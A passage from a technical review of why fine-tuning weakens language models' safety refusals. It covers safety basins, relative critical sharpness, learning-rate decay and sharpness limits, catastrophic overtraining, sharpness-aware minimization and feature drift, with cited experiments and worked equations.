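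Chen and colleagues also propose that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. They tested this on small GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, pretrained by several methods. The model pretrained with noise added to its weights did best both under strong noise and after long fine-tuning runs. But random noise can rank models wrongly. Under the strongest noise, a model pretrained with mild noise in its internal activations had a lower loss on pretraining-style text than the model pretrained with AdamW (4.97 compared with 7.41), but its loss was higher after the longest fine-tuning run on code (11.72 compared with 8.07). The largest noise also moved the weights about 100 times as far as the largest fine-tuning update. At equal distance, fine-tuning did far more damage than noise, so noise is not an upper limit in that sense.

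In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how moving a model's weights in different directions affects its refusals. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version to get an "alignment direction". They then measured how far a model could move along this direction, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before it became unsafe.

| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
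|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the result as a narrow safety basin. They attribute the danger to movement perpendicular to the alignment direction, but something else must also contribute, because models tolerate random directions fairly well, and those are nearly perpendicular too. Cosine similarity with the alignment direction was about 0.0006 for harmful updates and about 0.0085 for random directions.

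They also trained Llama-2 on news classification with 10% harmful examples mixed in. A penalty on perpendicular movement reduced the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without changing task accuracy. Part of that benefit may come from keeping the weights closer to where they started.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It hypothesizes that safety behaviours occupy a separate region of the landscape that task training leaves largely undisturbed. In its experiments, models' responses before and after fine-tuning had correlations above 0.77 on safety data, but low or negative correlations on task and general data.

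This can be consistent with a narrow basin if a small change is enough to switch a model from refusing to answering. Guo and colleagues found evidence of this by reading out which words each layer of a model favoured. After benign fine-tuning, words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more. Most of the refusal mechanism can therefore survive even though the model no longer refuses.

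### Testing the new task's own update

If direction matters this much, the obvious direction to test is the one the later run will take. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, define a measure that does this. Let u be the update direction computed from the new task, so that a step with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηu. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η at which the old loss exceeds its starting value:

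η_c = the smallest η > 0 for which L_old(θ − ηu) > L_old(θ).

Relative critical sharpness is 2/η_c. A high value means that even a small step along the new task's update makes the old loss worse.

To second order, one step of size η along the new task's update u changes the old loss by about −η(u·g) + ½η² uᵀHu, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the old loss. If u·g = 1 and uᵀHu = 100,000, the old loss falls until η reaches 0.00001, then rises and passes its starting value at 0.00002. Relative critical sharpness is approximately uᵀHu/(u·g), so it is high if the old loss curves steeply along the update or if the update initially does little to reduce the old loss.

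Kalra and colleagues find η_c by a line search, which only has to compute the loss at trial points:

1. Compute the update direction u from the new data, using the planned optimizer.
2. Try a step size. If the old loss is below its starting value, keep doubling the step until it is above. Otherwise keep halving the step until it is below.
3. The critical value now lies between the last two steps. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat until the ends differ by less than about 6%.

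This measurement takes five or six evaluations of the loss if the initial guess is good. Ordinary sharpness calculations can need hundreds of passes involving second derivatives, which fast attention software often does not support. Adam's update depends on its running averages, so to measure saved checkpoints without the original optimizer state, Kalra and colleagues rebuilt these averages over 100 steps while keeping the weights fixed.

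### The OLMo-2 data-mix experiment

Kalra and colleagues used the measure to choose a data mix for OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose ordinary critical sharpness rose during pretraining. To improve the model's mathematics without losing general knowledge, they mixed mathematical text with some of the original pretraining data. For each proportion, they computed the update and measured how far the weights could move along it before the loss on each of several tasks rose.

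When the mix was mostly mathematical text, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high for the pretraining data as for the other tasks. Adding pretraining data lowered it, but when the mix was almost entirely pretraining data, sharpness rose for mathematics and general knowledge. The curves crossed at about 70% pretraining data, the mix predicted to allow the largest learning rate before any task suffered.

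They then trained the model on about a billion tokens at each of several proportions of pretraining data and learning rates. Mathematics scores were generally highest in runs with little pretraining data and a high learning rate, which went past the critical step for the pretraining loss. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, held up best in runs that stayed below that step. The best compromise used about 60% pretraining data, close to the predicted 70%, and a learning rate of 0.00003.

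This is a useful result for a measurement that takes so little compute, although "best" depends on how much one values mathematics relative to general knowledge. The result also comes from only one model and one pair of data sources. A second calculation, using OLMo-2's full mix for its next training stage, again suggested about 60%, whereas its developers had used 47%. Kalra and colleagues did not train models to test this prediction.

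### Applying the measure to refusals

The definition works for any two losses, so the old loss could be a refusal loss, but no one appears to have published that measurement. Guo and colleagues measured the sharpness of a refusal loss before and after fine-tuning, but not along the new task's update. Springer and colleagues' overlap score uses the update's direction, but only after the run has finished.

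A natural choice of refusal loss is the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to a set of harmful requests. This divergence starts at zero and almost any step raises it, so the critical step would be zero under the current definition. The definition should instead use the first step at which the divergence exceeds a small tolerance, such as the 0.02 that limits the change in the refusal rate to 10 percentage points.

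In the one-number example, where the model refuses with probability 0.99, suppose a step of size 1 along the update lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1. The quadratic estimate of the divergence reaches 0.02 at a step size of about 2.0, but the true divergence reaches it at about 1.5, when the model still refuses nearly 96% of the time. A line search would find the correct step size because it evaluates the true divergence.

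The same procedure could help a developer decide how many refusal examples to include in the later run. Peng and colleagues showed that such examples can have a large effect. Training on 100 harmful examples brought Llama-2's harmful-response rate on 520 test requests to 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples, the rate was 0.2%.

A single measurement at the start would miss damage from curvature coupling, because a search along the first update cannot detect whether later updates turn towards the sensitive directions. Repeating the search at several checkpoints of a short pilot run would be more likely to detect this.

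### Two objections to sharpness

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that one can change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct product is 1. The loss is (ab − 1)²/2. At any perfect solution its sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) but about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs of weights compute the same function. One can do something similar in language models, for example by doubling the query weights and halving the key weights in a standard attention layer, which leaves the output unchanged.

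Scaling the test to the size of the weights solves the problem in this example. If both weights grow by 1%, their product grows by about 2% at either solution. Peng and colleagues scale their random directions layer by layer for this reason. Chen and colleagues add noise of the same size to every weight, so comparisons between the basins of different model families, such as Llama and Mistral, could partly reflect differences in weight scale.

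The objection is weaker against the damage estimate from the previous section, ½ΔᵀHΔ. Rescaling the weights changes the curvature of the old loss, but the estimate stays the same if the update is rescaled to match. An optimizer usually won't rescale its update this way, so rescaling the weights beforehand can change what the later run forgets. A measure used for forecasting should detect that difference. Relative critical sharpness does, because it uses the update the optimizer would actually make.

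The other objection is that sharpness may not predict how well a model generalizes, meaning how well it does on unseen examples. Many researchers have hoped that flat solutions would generalize better, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues found no reliable link in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), which used measures that allow for rescaling. Sharpness tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models did better on data unlike their training data.

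Whether or not flat models do better on new examples, curvature matters for forgetting. If the weights move by a small, known amount, the curvature along that path determines most of the change in the old loss. But the finding does matter for studies that compare finished models, because if a higher learning rate produces both a flatter model and a more durable one, flatness may not be the cause of the durability.

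### Comparing runs that have learned equally well

After the later run, the developer must decide whether its settings were better than the alternatives. Suppose run A reaches a training loss of 1.0 after 300 steps, and its model then answers 6% of harmful requests. Run B takes 900 steps to reach the same loss, and its model then answers 10%. If A continues to step 900, its model may reach a loss of 0.8 and answer 12%. A comparison at step 900 would favour B, even though A did less damage for the same amount of learning.

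Comparing the runs' safety at equal loss on the new task avoids this mistake. This requires saving checkpoints throughout each run and measuring their loss on the same examples. Repeating the comparison at several loss values is worthwhile because the ranking may change as training goes on. Each setting also needs several random seeds, because the seed alone can shift the harmful-response rate by several points.

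Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also argue for measuring learning and safety together. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets for five epochs, using LoRA with four settings, and asked each checkpoint 1,840 harmful questions. They selected checkpoints for comparison by task accuracy or safety rather than matching them on loss.

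They also tested SafeLoRA, a method that projects parts of a finished LoRA update onto directions taken from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model. They report both its safest checkpoint and its most accurate one. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the harmful-response rate, both in per cent.

| Model and training data | Before | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
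|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Qwen-8B, science reasoning | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
| Qwen-4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

In the top row, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had lost most of what the model learned about mathematics, so its low harmful-response rate is not a fair measure of the method. The most accurate checkpoint, which is a better comparison, learned almost as much as ordinary LoRA and answered fewer than half as many harmful requests. For the Qwen model trained on science reasoning, SafeLoRA reduced accuracy and increased harmful answers. The differences in these two rows are only a few points, and the experiments varied the LoRA settings rather than repeating each one with many seeds.

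The result also depended on when the models were tested. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and then declined. For both 8-billion-parameter models, the average rate ended close to where it started. A developer who tested only after one epoch would have reached a more pessimistic conclusion than one who tested after five.

### When the safety score is wrong

The high harmful-response rate for ordinary LoRA in the bottom row of the table partly reflects a loss of ordinary language ability. The training task required single-letter answers, and some of the resulting models also answered harmful questions with single letters. Llama Guard 3, the automatic judge, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. SafeLoRA appears to repair the damage almost completely, but part of that improvement may be a return to full sentences.

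Simpler judges make related mistakes. The keyword test used by Peng and colleagues counts nonsense as a harmful answer, because nonsense contains no refusal phrase. An unaligned Llama-2 model also sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the test wrongly counted this as a refusal. These errors make the outer parts of a safety landscape hard to interpret, but they don't account for the safety basin, since Llama-2 was still fluent at distances where its refusals had already failed.

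Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of test can change the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to the SORRY-Bench questions but more to the BeaverTails-Intent questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks only whether the model complied. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe information. In the smallest Llama model, harmfulness sometimes fell during training while compliance rose.

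Evaluators of a later run can avoid some of these errors by counting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers, which flags many incoherent ones. A person can then read a sample of the rest. For a model trained to reply with single letters, they suggest turning the harmful requests into multiple-choice questions, so that the test matches how people will use the model.

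Even an accurate harmful-response rate can't distinguish between an old behaviour that is gone and one that has been outweighed. Guo and colleagues found that putting a fixed, refusal-style opening before a fine-tuned model's answers cut its harmful-response rate by 50% without changing the weights. The opening gave the model no new information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept much of its ability to recognise them.

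## The starting checkpoint and the learning rate that produced it

The later run determines how far the weights move and in which direction, but the curvature of the old loss along that path also depends on earlier training. The learning rate of that earlier training, especially near its end, limits how sharply the loss can curve. Two checkpoints with the same test scores may therefore lose different amounts of their earlier performance in the same later run.

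### Why the learning rate limits sharpness

For a single weight x with loss ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, the slope is Sx, so a gradient step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηS)x. If η is 0.1 and S is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weight crosses the minimum every time but gets closer to it. If S is 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The threshold between converging and diverging is S = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

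With many weights, the same thing happens along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the sharpness is above 2/η. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and its sharpness changes as the weights move, usually rising. Researchers call this tendency progressive sharpening and have no accepted explanation for it.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run in which a small image classifier was trained on full gradients with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until the training loss went up. The run did not diverge, because the sharpness then dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated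 in a regime called the edge of stability, while the loss kept falling over longer periods.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation can't explain the drop, because the curvature of a quadratic never changes. Damian and colleagues (2023) explained it with the next term of the Taylor expansion, in an argument that Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, set out step by step. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the centre of the oscillation, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

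∇L + Sxu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at the centre. Since x changes sign at every step, the middle term roughly cancels over two steps. The last term does not, because x² is positive on both sides. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so every swing also pushes the weights a little towards lower sharpness.

The sharpness therefore changes by about η(α − ½βx²) per step, where α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of ∇S. The sharpness rises while the swings are small and falls once x² exceeds 2α/β.

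The loss ½yx² − y shows this with two weights, x and y. The curvature along x is y, and both α and β are 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, y rises by about 0.1 per step while x is small. After y passes 20, the swings in x grow, and when x² exceeds 2, y falls. The two weights then cycle around y = 20 and x² = 2. Damian and colleagues call this mechanism self-stabilization.

Cohen and colleagues simplify the picture by following the average of the zigzag path instead of each step. When one direction is at the limit, this average, the central flow, obeys

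dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the mean squared size of the swings. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. At the limit it takes the value that stops the sharpness from rising further, which is again 2α/β. The derivation is informal, but the resulting equation predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network accurately. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, describe it as gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

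The learning rate is a source of implicit bias because the boundary of the central flow depends on it, whereas the path of ordinary gradient flow does not. A run with a large learning rate cannot settle in sharp regions that would be stable for a run with a small one.

### Adam's limit, and what decay does to it

Adam rescales each weight's step, so its limit applies to a rescaled curvature. Let P be the diagonal matrix whose entries are √ν, where ν is Adam's running average of a weight's squared gradient. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−½)HP^(−½). For a single weight with curvature h, this is just h/√ν. In *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Regis and Chewi (2026) give its limit as

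(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, the second factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the limit is 38/η.

With a learning rate of 0.0003, the preconditioned sharpness can rise to a limit of about 127,000. Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate towards the end, because this reduces the loss. If the rate falls to 0.00003, the limit rises tenfold, to about 1.27 million, and if the rate falls to zero, the limit disappears. Weight decay hardly affects the limit. By a formula that Kalra and colleagues derive, a weight decay of 0.1 would lower it by only 1.9. After the limit rises, the sharpness still takes training steps to climb.

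Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, tested how closely 13 optimizers follow their predicted curvature limits. When they trained a small image classifier on full gradients, typical curvature ranged from 0.79 to 21 times the limit, and was highest under AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam. Plain gradient descent also exceeded its limit, by up to 62% at high learning rates. Adam and AdamW stayed much closer, with medians of 0.96 and 0.97 times their limits. Lee and Lee attribute the discrepancies to updates that do not point along the sharpest direction, and they propose measuring curvature along the actual update instead.

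A second difficulty in applying Adam's limit to forgetting is that the limit constrains h/√ν, so the ordinary curvature h can keep rising if the gradients grow too. In a run that Regis and Chewi report with RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, the preconditioned sharpness hovered at its limit while the ordinary sharpness climbed steadily. The damage estimate uses the ordinary curvature, so the limit does not cap the damage directly, though it still gives a reason to expect sharper checkpoints after decay.

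Until 2026, the averaged descriptions covered only optimizers without momentum. Regis and Chewi derived versions for Adam from the edge coupling, a function of two successive states of the optimizer. Its stationary points are the states where the optimizer stands still or alternates between two positions. At the edge of stability, the weights jump from one side of a centre to the other at every step. The size of these jumps changes more slowly, and the centre drifts more slowly still. Of the two kinds of average they describe, rod flow removes only the step-to-step jumps, while central flow also removes the changes in their size. Both followed AdamW closely on a small network, but this test also used full gradients.

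### The effect of gradient noise

Language models train on batches, and gradient noise lowers the sharpness at which training settles. Noise adds to the oscillation at every step, so at exactly 2/η the swings would keep growing. They can hold steady only if the sharpness is somewhat lower, where each step shrinks the existing swing by about as much as the noise adds. Liao and colleagues calculate the gap below 2/η as

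ηβσ_u²/(4α),

where σ_u² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. In the two-weight example, a noise variance of 40 lowers the resting point from 20 to 19. Halving the batch size doubles the variance and lowers it to 18. If the learning rate then drops tenfold, the limit rises to 200 and the gap shrinks as well, so decay leaves even more room for sharpening than it does without noise. Liao and colleagues checked their formula on image classifiers.

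Momentum complicates this because its effect depends on batch size. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by SGD with momentum and measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. On average, this curvature settled near 2(1 − β₁)/η with small batches and 2(1 + β₁)/η with large ones. Their form of momentum sums past gradients, whereas Adam averages them. In Adam's convention, the two limits at β₁ = 0.9 are 2/η and 38/η, so enough gradient noise can remove the 19-fold increase that momentum otherwise allows. Nobody has established where Adam-trained language models fall in that range. Both limits are inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold decay raises them tenfold.

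### Sharpness in language-model checkpoints

Kalra and colleagues tested whether language models follow this pattern by training a small GPT-style model with AdamW on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. The preconditioned sharpness fell during the warmup, stayed at its limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose during the decay.

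They also measured the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Its critical sharpness dropped early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of the four trillion tokens. It kept rising during mid-training, a further stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text. This fits the theory, but OLMo-2's learning rate fell continuously after warmup, so we can't use these checkpoints to separate the effect of a lower rate from the effect of more training.

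Rofin and colleagues could separate them better, because two of the five models they measured, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, had a long constant-rate phase. They used a proxy for sharpness: how much the predictions changed, in KL divergence, when they added random noise to the weights. In both models this change stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. They also fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints and found that forgetting of general capabilities jumped at the same point.

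The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate is responsible, since the long phase at a constant rate had little effect. But Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Developers may change other things when they lower the rate, as OLMo-2's did by switching to selected text for mid-training. The measure is also less direct than it looks, because for small noise it reflects the average curvature over all directions, while the edge of stability limits the largest curvature. Every checkpoint had the same number of fine-tuning steps, so the checkpoints were not compared at the same loss.

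### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pretraining nearly always improves a base model, but it can make the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. (A different Springer and colleagues proposed the Alignment Instability Condition.) They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The checkpoint pretrained on three trillion tokens ended up about 3% worse on an instruction-following test and 2% worse on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B, at least up to three trillion tokens.

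The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer, Goyal and colleagues pretrained small models (15 to 90 million weights) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Models with more pretraining still lost more performance, both from random noise of a fixed size and from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

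This counts against the idea that the final learning rate alone determines fragility, but decay could still play a large role. The decay phase lengthens with the run, so the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, when the limit on sharpness was high and sharpness could increase. Perhaps more training makes a model sharper only when the learning rate is low enough to allow it, which would also fit the flat stretch in SmolLM3.

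Springer, Goyal and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise. In a network of width d, noise of standard deviation γ then adds at least about 2dγ²s to the loss. If 2dγ² is 2, learning a feature of strength 3 removes 9 units of loss and adds 6, while learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2. Learning the later, weaker features therefore improves the model when there is no noise but makes it worse when there is. This argument doesn't rely on a learning-rate limit. It proves that overtraining is eventually unavoidable in the linear network, but not in a language model.

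### Training for a flatter checkpoint

If sharpness causes some of the forgetting, lowering it during pretraining should help. Watts and colleagues tried this in three ways. The most direct was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

minimize over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Each step computes the gradient, moves the weights uphill by a distance ρ and computes a second gradient there. It then applies this second gradient to the original weights. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, this objective adds a penalty of ½Sρ², where S is the sharpness. With ρ = 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.25 at a sharpness of 200 and 0.025 at a sharpness of 20.

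They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights using either SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned them at many learning rates to compare forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. In the 60-million-weight models with the most pretraining, fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM, or 80% less forgetting with SAM. The SAM models also forgot less when the pretraining losses were equal, which suggests the difference wasn't only due to SAM training more slowly and so avoiding overtraining.

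The other two methods changed only the learning-rate schedule. Higher peak rates in pretraining reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse. Shorter decay phases also reduced forgetting. Decaying over the last 20% of the run gave the best pretrained model, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest phase tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. The edge of stability would predict both results, since a high rate keeps the sharpness low and a short decay gives it little time to rise.

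Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along the fine-tuning update, which is the quantity in the damage estimate. Both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered it. This measurement is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than sharpness in random directions, but they made it at only one fine-tuning learning rate and on one dataset.

SAM was most useful near the end of pretraining. Using it only during the decay phase kept much of the benefit for about 10% more computation. A later experiment used SAM on OLMo-2-1B during 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The SAM model started slightly behind on general tests, at 42.9 against 43.2, but at matched fine-tuning loss it forgot 31% less after training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems. It forgot 22% less on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less on the instruction dataset Tülu-3. A flatter checkpoint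 evidently doesn't protect equally against every later run, because there was no improvement on MusicPile, a set of texts about music that had shown one of the largest gains in the small models.

### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and omitted the decay. They pretrained models with one and eight billion weights, using either a constant learning rate after warmup or one of three kinds of decay. They then fine-tuned every model on a version of the Tülu-3 data, choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each. The table gives the difference between the constant-rate model and the best model with decay. A higher loss is worse and a higher score is better.

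| Training before fine-tuning | Weights | Loss before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| Pretraining | 8 billion | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 1 billion | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| Pretraining and mid-training | 8 billion | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1 billion | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| The same, then mid-training | 1 billion | +0.055 | +1.4 |

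The constant-rate models were worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards in every row. The gains are small, but the comparison is demanding because the best decay schedule was chosen separately for each column. The models with decay were about two to three times as sharp, as measured by the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Across the one-billion-weight models, sharpness correlated at −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning, though this is based on only a handful of schedules.

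These scores combine what the models kept with what they learned, so they do not measure forgetting alone. A constant-rate model might score higher because it learns the new data more easily. Watts and colleagues hold the amount of learning fixed, so their results are more informative about forgetting.

Most people planning a later run can't repeat the pretraining, but they can start from an intermediate checkpoint if the developer has published one, as some do. A checkpoint from just before the learning rate decays should tolerate larger weight changes than the final one, but it starts with a higher loss. If only the final checkpoint is available, a lower fine-tuning learning rate may compensate for some of its sharpness.

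### Does a low final rate make refusals fragile?

These experiments all measured pretraining loss or general capabilities, not refusals, and a checkpoint that is flat for pretraining text may not be flat for refusals. Watts and colleagues explicitly leave reinforcement learning and preference training as open questions.

The same theory can be applied to the post-training that teaches refusals, since supervised fine-tuning often ends with a falling learning rate too. As the rate falls, the limit on the sharpness of the post-training loss rises, and if the model is learning refusals at that point, their loss may become sharper. The model would then easily lose the behaviours it learned last in the next run. The theory of Springer and colleagues also suggests this, since it ties the loss of alignment to the sharpness of the alignment loss. But no published experiment seems to vary the learning-rate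 decay in safety training and then measure how well refusals survive.

The prediction may not hold, because post-training is short and usually starts at a low learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, Adam's limit on sharpness is already 3.8 million, and the run may end long before the sharpness reaches it. In that case, the decay would have no effect through this mechanism.

Decay could even make refusals more durable. It lets a model fit its training data more closely, which would make the model more confident when it refuses. Suppose safety training at a constant learning rate produces a 95% probability of refusal, and adding a decay raises this to 99%. If a later run lowers the log-odds of refusing by 3 in both models, the first refuses 49% of the time and the second 83%. But if the second model is also sharper, so that the same run lowers its log-odds by 6, it refuses only 20% of the time.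 Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

Recently learned behaviours could also be fragile for reasons unrelated to sharpness. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity, an account in which each dataset a model has trained on pulls it back with a force proportional to the dataset's size. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so further training tends to return the model to its pretrained behaviour. This account's formula does not include the learning rate.

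An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training copies of one model on the same safety data, ending some runs at a constant learning rate and others with a decay, and then fine-tuning all the copies on the same harmless dataset. If the copies refused with equal confidence before fine-tuning, elasticity alone would give no reason to expect a difference at matched loss, while the sharpness account predicts that the decayed copies would lose more of their refusals.

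## Choosing the learning rate

Someone planning a later run often cannot change the starting checkpoint but can choose the learning rate. A higher rate can cause more forgetting even when runs reach the same loss, and gradient flow cannot explain this difference.

### Four models at matched loss

Rofin and colleagues tested this on the one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, using AdamW with a batch size of 256 and no weight decay. They raised the learning rate over the first 20 steps and then held it constant, to separate its effect from that of its schedule. Each run ended when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving or it reached 30,000 steps. During each run, they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

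All four models lost some general ability. Rofin and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, higher learning rates gave lower accuracy. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, accuracy fell quickly at first and then stayed mostly level, so stopping those runs a little earlier would have preserved very little accuracy.

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight change can't explain the gap, because runs with the same training loss have moved equally far as measured by the objective. But equal loss doesn't imply equal distance in weight space, as the two-weight example showed. The high-rate runs may have moved further, or in more damaging directions. Measuring the length of each weight change would help distinguish these explanations.

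### Feature drift

What Rofin and colleagues did measure was feature drift, the change in a model's internal representations. They compared the models before and after fine-tuning at the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In each model they found the k directions along which this vector varies most from one piece of text to another. If the rows of Q_base and Q_FT are those directions before and after fine-tuning, the mean principal angle is

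MPA = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. The angle is zero if the two sets of directions span the same space, and it grows as the spaces turn away from each other. Suppose k = 1, and the main direction was (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. The singular value is then 0.8 and the angle is 0.64 radians, or about 37 degrees.

At any training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger mean principal angles. As a check, Rofin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features. In Gemma 3, the distance between these features before and after fine-tuning correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle.

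The angle summarises the main directions of variation in ordinary text. A refusal may depend on a direction that contributes little to that variation, so a small angle would be weak evidence that refusals had survived.

### Why larger steps might cost more drift

Most of the difference in drift between learning rates appeared early in training, while the losses were still similar. Rofin and colleagues therefore examined each of the first 100 steps by evaluating the model at several points between the old weights and the new ones. Along each step, drift grew roughly in proportion to distance, while the loss fell steeply and then flattened, because the gradient is accurate only near the point where the optimizer computed it.

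A larger step therefore buys less learning for each unit of drift. Suppose a step of size s lowers the loss by 0.010s − 0.001s² and adds 0.01s radians of drift. To lower the loss by 0.072:

| Step size | Loss reduction per step | Steps needed | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 3 | 0.12 |

The larger steps get there in fewer than half as many updates, but with 50% more drift.

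This calculation assumes that each new step begins with the same slope as the one before and that the drift from successive steps adds up, but neither has to be true. In the two-weight model, the loss also flattens along each step, but gradient descent moves in a straight line and ends at the same point whatever the step size. With small steps, the same flattening is spread over several updates. Small steps reduce drift only if recomputing the gradient gives a better direction than continuing straight. This is plausible in a neural network, where the gradient changes direction as the weights move, but the measurements along single steps don't establish it.

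### A network small enough to follow

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input xᵢ by two trained weights and adds up the results:

output = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ.

In the network, the strength of feature i is the product wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The network started with the features of an imaginary pretraining task and was then trained by SGD on a new task that shared only some of them. There were fewer training examples than features, so many solutions fitted the new data perfectly. Runs with a small learning rate fitted the new data and stayed closer to the old features, while runs with a large learning rate lost much more of the features that only the old task used.

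The algebra shows how step size can matter here when it didn't in the two-weight model. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to one feature's strength w. A gradient step with learning rate η changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. The strength then changes by about −ηg(u² + v²), and

u² + v² = √(D² + 4w²), where D = u² − v².

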